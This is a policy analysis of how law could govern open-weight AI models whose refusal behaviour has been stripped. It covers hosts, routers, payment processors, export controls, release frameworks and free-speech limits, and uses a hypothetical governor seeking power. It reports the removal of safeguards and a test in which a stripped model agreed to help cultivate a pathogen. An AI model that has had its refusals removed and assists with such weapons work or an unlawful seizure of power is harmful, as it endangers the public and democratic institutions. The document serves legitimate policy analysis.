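Venice.ai offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 10a Labs. Venice also commissioned an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter model made by the French company Mistral, and this version reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Another of Venice's uncensored models costs $0.20 per million input tokens, so having it read a 200,000-token election code costs four cents.

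Venice markets itself as a private, uncensored alternative to the big chatbots and says it keeps users' conversations in their own browsers. Its founder, Erik Voorhees, defends it as protection against surveillance and censorship. That is a serious argument for people living under the kind of government the governor wants, though the governor's staff could use the service too. Closing Venice would not remove its commissioned model from circulation, because others had already published 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face.

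Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, makes a narrower case for its service. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that one of its founders argues defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". The company began selling access to a stripped version of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It added a cheaper service based on a DeepSeek model in October, in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Wright's *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026) reports that the company advertised the cheaper service to "defenders".

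Security staff sometimes need such models, as Hugging Face found during its own investigation. But Abliteration.ai had not introduced robust identity checks when SC Media described the service, so it couldn't reliably tell defenders from attackers. Wright also cites a TechCrunch test in which the company's model agreed to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen, a task that has little to do with protecting websites.

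The company does set some limits. A spokesperson said its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). For everything else, it sells a filter with the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Customers write their own rules, and the filter then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request, according to its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. This is useful to an employer that wants to control its staff, but it would not restrain the governor, because his office would be the customer writing the rules.

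Pressuring a single host may achieve little. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertises one connection to models stripped of refusal behavior at several providers, with automatic fallback if one provider is unavailable. If one host dropped a model, the router's customers might not notice. A legislature would have to put the same duty on routers and hosts, since routers also sell access.

Wright reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

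### What a law could require of hosts

The duty that best fits a mandate is for providers to test every model they host for the required disposition and stop offering the ones that fail. They could use the same pairs of lawful and unlawful requests that the developer had to use before release, and retest whenever they changed the model. Many providers also run models that customers have fine-tuned, so they would have to test those too. The hospital's model would pass if ordinary fine-tuning had weakened its refusals only a little.

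American and EU law don't require hosts to test the models they serve. China's refusal targets come closest to such a requirement, because they apply to services offered to the public. Testing doesn't compromise users' privacy, because the provider sends its own questions to the model and doesn't read anyone's conversations.

A model that passes can still help with a power grab if the aide splits the work into innocent-looking requests. The law could require a filter outside the model to catch this, usually a second model that reads requests and answers. A customer cannot switch this filter off. American and EU law, unlike China's, impose no general duty to filter a chatbot's political answers.

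Filtering invades privacy much more than testing does because the filter has to read everything. If a provider handled ten million requests a day and the filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would block 10,000 innocent requests a day or send them to a human reviewer. Wrongly flagged political requests would often come from election lawyers, journalists and campaign staff. A filtering requirement would also conflict with services that encrypt conversations so that even the host can't read them, unless the filter ran inside the protected part of the chip.

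Customer identification has more precedent. Banks have to verify who their customers are, and Chinese rules in force since 2023 require services that generate text or images to verify their users. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training certain large models, but the rule never took effect. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Neither measure would have revealed that an American customer was running a model with its safety behavior removed.

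An identity check attaches a name to every question. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped a state from forcing a civil rights group to reveal its members, because exposure would discourage people from joining. A list of people who had asked a model how to resist the governor could do similar harm. The check also would not exclude the governor's aide, since a state office is easy to verify. It makes more sense as a condition for an exemption that would let hosts offer stripped models to vetted security firms and researchers.

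An independent prosecutor who later opened a case could use logs to show that someone in the governor's office had asked for grounds to discard ballots. But the governor's allies could also demand logs to see what his successor's lawyers had asked. Promises to delete logs give only partial protection. In 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case.

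Chinese services must already keep records and notify the authorities when they find users breaking the law. A democratic legislature should require less. The host could record the account, the time and the exact version of the model, but not the conversation, and release the record only on a judge's order. These records would be enough to prove that a state office had used a model stripped of its safety behavior. Even so, they need a short retention period. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep data on nearly everyone's communications.

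American law offers a partial model for reporting abuse. Online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they learn of it, though they don't have to search for it. But a petition to discard ballots may be lawful, so a reporting duty should cover only clear cases, such as a request to draft orders that defy a court ruling. The reports would also have to go to a body outside the governor's control, because the state police may be helping him.

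### Export controls after publication

American export controls generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. When the Commerce Department tried to restrict the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, its rule covered only closed models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

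An episode with closed models shows how powerful control over hosting can be. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in an unpublished letter that the company needed a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Khawam reports. Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

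Such a letter could not affect copies of published weights, so proposals for open models focus on companies other than the developer. The Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering restricting Moonshot through the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need licenses to receive American goods and technology. Lawfare describes both ideas and a letter in which NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations opposed broad restrictions.

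Liability for hosting could remove Kimi K3 from American services, but it would exclude models based on their developer's nationality. Hosting Kimi would be risky even if its safeguards were intact and it refused the governor, while hosting a Llama model stripped of its safeguards would not be. The disruption would also be large. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the tokens in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

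The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company's own servers or to a derivative hosted in Europe. It recommends that governments regulate conduct instead of code. A duty to test for the disposition partly answers the question about bans, because it would apply equally to Chinese models, American models and derivatives of either.

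Congress has also considered restricting access to the chips that hosts rent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in limiting cloud access to advanced computing. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreign customers' remote use of restricted chips. That might make it harder for a foreign company to run a stripped Kimi K3 on American-owned machines, but it wouldn't affect the chips in the company's own country.

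Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check their customers, and would do little about domestic misuse. The objection about customer checks is stronger against controls on downloading than against controls on hosts, which already have customers. The objection about domestic misuse is decisive in the governor's case because neither he nor his aide is foreign.

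### Civitai and the card processors

Payment firms have already forced an AI site to delete models. The site, Civitai, is for sharing image models, and users had made many of them to imitate a particular person. It earned money by selling memberships and "Buzz", a currency that users spend to generate images.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. It also banned images of hypnosis and of guns pointed at people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. The site still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on them.

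These changes did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. In May, the site announced that the processor would stop serving it on Friday, May 23, after which users could not buy Buzz or start a membership by card (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) promised cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and urged users to buy annual memberships while they still could. The processor then left a day early, without warning.

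On May 22, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, whether a celebrity or a private individual, including images suitable for children. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), describes the removal as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment firms, which set a deadline of that week. Civitai also cited new American and European rules on AI, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the payment firms may not have been the only cause.

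Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their files, and users organized an archive on the chat service Discord. 404 Media later found that they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Card firms had less influence over Hugging Face because it doesn't depend on selling images to hobbyists. They did influence Tensor.Art, a Civitai rival that had let people import their Civitai models. In July, Tensor.Art disabled the import tool and banned sexual content and content based on real celebrities, citing requirements from card organizations.

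The pressure therefore changed what two commercial sites offered within a few months, but the models remained available elsewhere. It probably reduced casual use, since someone who had generated images on Civitai with a few clicks now had to find the model elsewhere and run it. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the reduction.

By October, Civitai had announced a separate site for safe-for-work material with card payments, while its main site would stay "freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025). A company that hosts language models stripped of their safety behavior could do the same, offering intact models on a site that takes cards and stripped ones on a site that doesn't.

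### Who decides what people may pay for

In letters sent in August 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged major payment companies to cut off sellers connected with tools for making fake sexual images of real people (deepfakes). The letters did not create a legal duty, but companies have good reason to take a request from 47 attorneys general seriously.

Informal pressure of this kind can violate the First Amendment. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled against an Illinois sheriff whose letters had led Visa and Mastercard to stop serving a classified ads site. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Attorneys general face less legal risk when they target deepfakes, which are often illegal, than they would if they targeted stripped models,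 which are usually legal. An attorney general allied with the governor could also write such letters about a service that their opponents use.

Payment firms also make their own rules, and the people affected have little say in them. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* accepts that people used some of Civitai's models to cause harm, but objects to the companies' power over lawful sexual content. In July 2025, Itch.io, a store for independent games, hid its adult titles from search after pressure from payment firms. A developer whose lawful game is hidden this way can't appeal to a court, because constitutional rights to free speech and due process restrain governments, not card companies.

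A legislature could answer much of this objection by limiting payment firms to carrying out others' decisions. The regulator would first have to show that a host sells models without the required disposition. The host could then correct the problem or appeal to a court, and payment firms would have to stop serving the host only if it lost the appeal.

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 is a partial precedent. It requires American payment systems to have procedures for blocking payments to illegal gambling sites. It also protects them from liability for blocking a payment they reasonably but wrongly believed was illegal. That protection encourages firms to block too much, so a law on models should protect them only when they block payments to hosts named in a final decision.

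Payment controls would affect some foreign hosts that a domestic regulator could not fine, since the big card networks operate in most countries. A host could switch to cryptocurrency, as Civitai planned to do, but that seems a poor substitute for cards. Civitai deleted all its models of real people to keep negotiating with payment firms, and later built a separate site where people could pay by card. Losing card payments would probably also hurt other hosts that need many ordinary customers.

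A payment block would hardly affect the governor's aide. *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* offers a free trial of Abliteration.ai's model, which might be enough to draft the petition.

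## When should open release be prohibited?

A government should probably prohibit an open release only if tests show that a retrained version of the model would substantially help someone kill large numbers of people, and only while no equally dangerous model is public. Keeping people from training away a model's protective dispositions is a weaker reason for a ban, because existing models can already do the governor's paperwork and a ban would leave the strongest models with a few companies and the governments that can pressure them.

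### The argument for a ban

The argument for prohibiting open release has three premises. First, above some level of capability, a model could do so much harm that people's safety depends on its refusals. Second, anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove those refusals. Third, a government that learns of the danger after the weights are published can't undo the release. If all three are true, developers should keep the weights of such models private.

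The most secure premise for prohibition is that open release can't be undone. Even NVIDIA and the other companies that signed a July 2026 letter against prohibiting open weights concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't close an open one. This is a reason to delay release when the risk is unclear, but a weaker reason to ban it permanently. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* observes that a model can become less risky while its developer holds it back, for example because software companies have had time to fix the flaws it could find.

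The premise about refusals also mostly holds. Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes models and sells fine-tuning, says refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. Before publishing its two Inkling models, it also tested versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model can be a longer-lasting safeguard than training it to refuse, so a developer that filters its training data may be able to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Developers could also put selected capabilities in separate modules during pretraining and leave those modules out of the release, though Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only at small scale. Neither method would help in the governor's case, because his aide needs ordinary office skills.

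Whether refusals become vital above some level of capability depends on the harm. Such a level plausibly exists for biological weapons, because a model that can guide a novice through the work is far more dangerous than one that can't. Open models passed the level needed for the governor's petition long ago.

A higher level of capability might matter for power grabs, however. A model that could run most of a government office by itself could replace the officials whose refusals now protect the public. With its safeguards removed, such a model would let the governor carry out orders those officials would refuse, as well as draft documents faster. Nobody seems to have measured how close open models are to this capability, so a legislature couldn't yet make it a legal threshold.

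### What a release adds

Even a dangerous model may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating this marginal risk:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
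3. List the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defenses.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left out part of the analysis. They judged that open models added little risk when used to search for software flaws automatically, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. But they judged that open models added considerable risk of fake intimate images, because people could fine-tune the models to depict a particular person and plausible defenses were hard to find.

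The assessment of software flaws is now out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for such flaws with open models. Since then, government testers have seen Kimi K3 complete a simulated network attack. The method can still account for this, because the comparison changes as models and defenses do.

The same steps apply to the governor's case, although none of the seven kinds of misuse involved seizing power. The main defenses against him are courts and officials who refuse unlawful orders. Another open model that drafts well would add almost no risk because it leaves both defenses in place, but a model that could do the officials' work would remove the second.

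Marginal risk can mislead a regulator that judges releases one at a time. Suppose it allows any model that is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest open model so far. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk after $n$ releases is:

$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.1^{\,n}$$

Although every release passed, the risk is 2.6 times the starting level $R_0$ after ten releases and almost 11 times after 25. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether such increases have changed the appropriate limit.

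A stricter solution is to set an absolute limit on risk. If the limit were twice the starting risk, the regulator would stop the eighth release in this example. But stopping a model that only matches one already public would achieve nothing. The law could therefore let developers publish models above the limit only if they add no measurable risk beyond that of models already available. Small increases could then no longer accumulate past the limit.

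Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that their framework is enough to decide whether a model should be released. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A regulator would also have to decide how much weight to give a small chance of enormous harm, and comparing the model with existing tools can't settle that.

### A lower limit for open weights

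In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues want a lower capability limit for open models than for closed ones. A closed model's provider can screen its customers, but an open release gives the same capabilities to casual users and well-funded teams alike. Tse and colleagues therefore judge an open model by what its best-equipped users could get it to do.

Another consideration is how well a society could withstand the harm. Open models can help with this, because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own machines. But a developer can't publish weights only in countries with good defenses, so a release that a country with strong courts could tolerate also reaches countries where a leader has already dismissed the judges.

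The assessment places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone strips the model's safeguards or maliciously retrains it, so the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access, for example to vetted researchers, or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, others, such as model hubs and hosts, have to respond.

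The structure is sensible, but Tse and colleagues leave the boundaries to overall judgment, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Their list of critical dangers covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The governor's plan fits none of these well, and his petition would probably leave a model in the green zone.

The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Z.AI says it first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then broadened access, including through a paid service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Its release statement is dated August 14, 2026, and that same month Abliteration.ai began selling access to a version with the refusals removed. Staging may have given defenders useful time, but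 it didn't prevent this removal.

Thinking Machines proposes similar stages, with hosted fine-tuning before open release. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model while the provider keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can withdraw access. A hospital could train a model this way to write discharge letters, but it would have to send patient records to the provider. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That would restrict fewer people than a full ban, but a single leak would make the weights openly available.

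### The July 2026 dispute

The companies involved mostly deny wanting a ban. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, and noted that companies with closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. The letter against prohibition appeared two days later with 25 signatories, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3, though Anthropic had not. The signatories included Hugging Face, Ollama, Nous Research and Venice, which sells access to uncensored models.

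OpenAI's warning conflicts less with its signature than it seems to, because the signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", which leaves room for restrictions later. They argue that open weights increase competition and give customers control over their own data, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers.

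Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models, which some officials were reportedly considering, would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with stricter controls on chips and on large-scale copying of American models' abilities.

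A mandatory test needs a consequence for failure, and in June Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. If the test included malicious retraining, this authority could stop many capable open releases, because open models lack the monitoring that can help closed models pass. Anthropic therefore supports a power that could prohibit individual open releases, although it opposes banning them all. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restrictions may favor large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

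The two sides disagree most about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories rely on the history of open-source software, in which many people find and fix flaws. The comparison works fairly well for cybersecurity, and Hugging Face's use of an open model to investigate the attack on its servers supports it. Amodei worries about biology, where an attacker might use a model to make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. For biological weapons, his argument is better than the signatories', though he offers it as a worry that testing should confirm or refute.

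Thinking Machines took a middle position with Inkling. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and concluded that publishing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. The company was judging its own product, and it acknowledges that it has no complete standard for the evidence that should justify moving from one stage of release to the next. The outside tests covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control, but none concentrated on people who want to take power.

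### Would a ban concentrate power?

Suppose a law lets only five companies hold the strongest models. Each company decides what its model refuses, and outsiders can't examine the weights for a hidden loyalty. Kapoor and colleagues cite this unilateral control as a reason to value open models, which let many people decide what behavior is acceptable. They also warn that many systems can fail together when they depend on the same few models.

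A government that controls licenses, contracts and export permits would have influence over all five companies. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. The Trump administration had already banned the company from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Neither action was an attempt to seize power, but a president attempting to do so could use the same means to demand a version without the protective disposition. The public would have no comparable model and might never learn that the version existed.

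A ban could thus leave officials using models that never refuse them, while everyone else depends on models those officials can switch off. The mandate is meant to prevent this, but it would offer little protection because the government would have to enforce it against itself.

The objection is weaker for a governor than for a president, because a governor can't easily coerce a large AI company based in another state. If only closed models were available, his aide and his successor's lawyers would have the same assistant, with its refusals intact. Banning open release would therefore help somewhat against local officials with limited influence, but it would make a national government more dangerous. A national seizure of power is worse and harder to reverse, so a ban seems like a bad trade.

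Open weights, like closed ones, distribute power unequally. A government can buy the hardware for the largest models more easily than a protest group can. It also has more use for a model whose safety behavior has been removed, because it can replace staff who might refuse orders. Its opponents mainly need help with lawful work, which intact models will do. For models able to run a whole office, these advantages could outweigh the benefit of broad access, making the case for keeping their weights private stronger than it is today.

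Biological weapons should be judged differently because one attacker with a dangerous model could cause a pandemic, and giving the same model to a million honest people wouldn't necessarily protect them. Preventing that may justify some concentration of control over AI. The law could reduce the harm from this concentration by limiting each prohibition to a fixed period and giving independent auditors access to the weights.

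The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would also reward companies for publishing models. Leading AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies using the exemption commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without threatening the companies' intellectual property. The institute admits that few models may meet all these conditions.

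Congress could also require the models to have protective dispositions when released, which would at least cover unmodified copies. But the exemption would let the largest companies work together more closely, so it could increase the concentration that the published models are supposed to reduce.

### Pending American powers to stop a release

Besides the bill that Senate negotiators discussed in September, several other proposals would let the federal government stop an AI model. They differ mainly in who decides and how much danger the decision-maker must show.

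| Proposal | Who could act | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, House, June 2026 | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage from specified causes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, House | Homeland security secretary, by shutdown order | An AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
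| SAFE AI Act, proposed by Senator Warner | No power to stop a release in Crowell & Moring's summary | Government-led testing and verification |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, House and Senate, September 2026 | Congress itself, by a general prohibition | The model meets the bill's definition of superintelligence |

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model, according to Crowell & Moring. Its condition that danger be imminent fits open weights poorly. The day before the weights are published, the harm may still be months away, because someone has to retrain the model and plan an attack. By the time the danger is imminent, an order to the developer can't control the copies other people already have. A law meant for open weights would have to require an assessment, before release, of what people could later do with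 a retrained version.

Anthropic's draft has the same problem. It would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to Baker Botts. The company's June framework covers a model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and the company that trained it earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research, Quartz reports. If the bill keeps those limits, it would not cover a dangerous model published by a smaller company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

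Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* that House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill in July after the OpenAI hack. The bill is probably the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote in the new Congress. That act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. No developer could keep that ability after publishing a model's weights, so if the requirement covered published weights, the act would ban open release by the companies it applies to, whether or not Congress intended that.

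None of these powers suits the governor's case. His plan needn't kill anyone, and most of the powers would belong to federal officials, who might misuse them. A president trying to stay in office unlawfully could suspend a model that his opponents rely on by calling it a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's requirement of a judge's order would provide some protection against this.

The midterm elections improved the chances that Congress will vote on a bill more than the chances that the bill will become law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted.

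Anthropic's draft also faces opposition from the other direction. It would override some state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and Democrats have largely resisted weakening state safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. A federal power to stop releases therefore seems unlikely in 2027, unless another serious incident changes the president's mind.

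### Are weights speech?

A ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a mathematician's encryption code was speech and that the government could not require a license before he published it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Programmers write such code partly to explain ideas to one another. The government could reasonably claim that weights deserve less protection than such code, because an automatic process produces them and nobody can read an argument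 in them.

If courts did treat weights as speech, the legality of a ban would depend largely on the reason for it. In the DVD case, the judges upheld a restriction on code because the restriction targeted what the program did. A ban on models that measurably help people make biological weapons has a similar justification. A ban on models that don't refuse certain political requests would be harder to defend, because the government would be deciding which political requests a published model may answer, and courts usually strike down laws that restrict speech based on its content.

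Requiring permission before publication also raises the problem the Supreme Court addressed in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it struck down a state's system for approving films. The Court held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court to stop it and prove there that the film is unprotected. A law on weights could likewise set a short deadline for the government's tests and allow release if the government doesn't sue in time. Anthropic's draft comes closer to this procedure than a power that lets a cabinet secretary act alone.

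### Equal models published abroad

In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. An American ban on open weights could fail the same way, and faster, because Chinese companies already publish many of the leading open models.

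A ban on publishing a frontier American model would probably delay access only until about the time a foreign developer published an equal one. The Manhattan Institute cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025. The ban might therefore gain about half a year. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws found with the model, but it is far too short to prepare for a new virus.

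A longer delay would require other countries to adopt the same limit. Amodei concedes that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would suffer from them too. The framework that Z.AI helped write gives this view some support, since developers who follow it would suspend a release in the red zone. But the framework is voluntary, and a single developer that ignores it could make a model available to everyone.

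A ban that applied only to American developers could even weaken protective dispositions. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. Without new American releases, more users would turn to Chinese models. American law could require a domestic developer to publish a model that refuses the governor, although someone could later remove that behavior. It couldn't require the same of a developer in China, where the law mandates refusals that protect the state.
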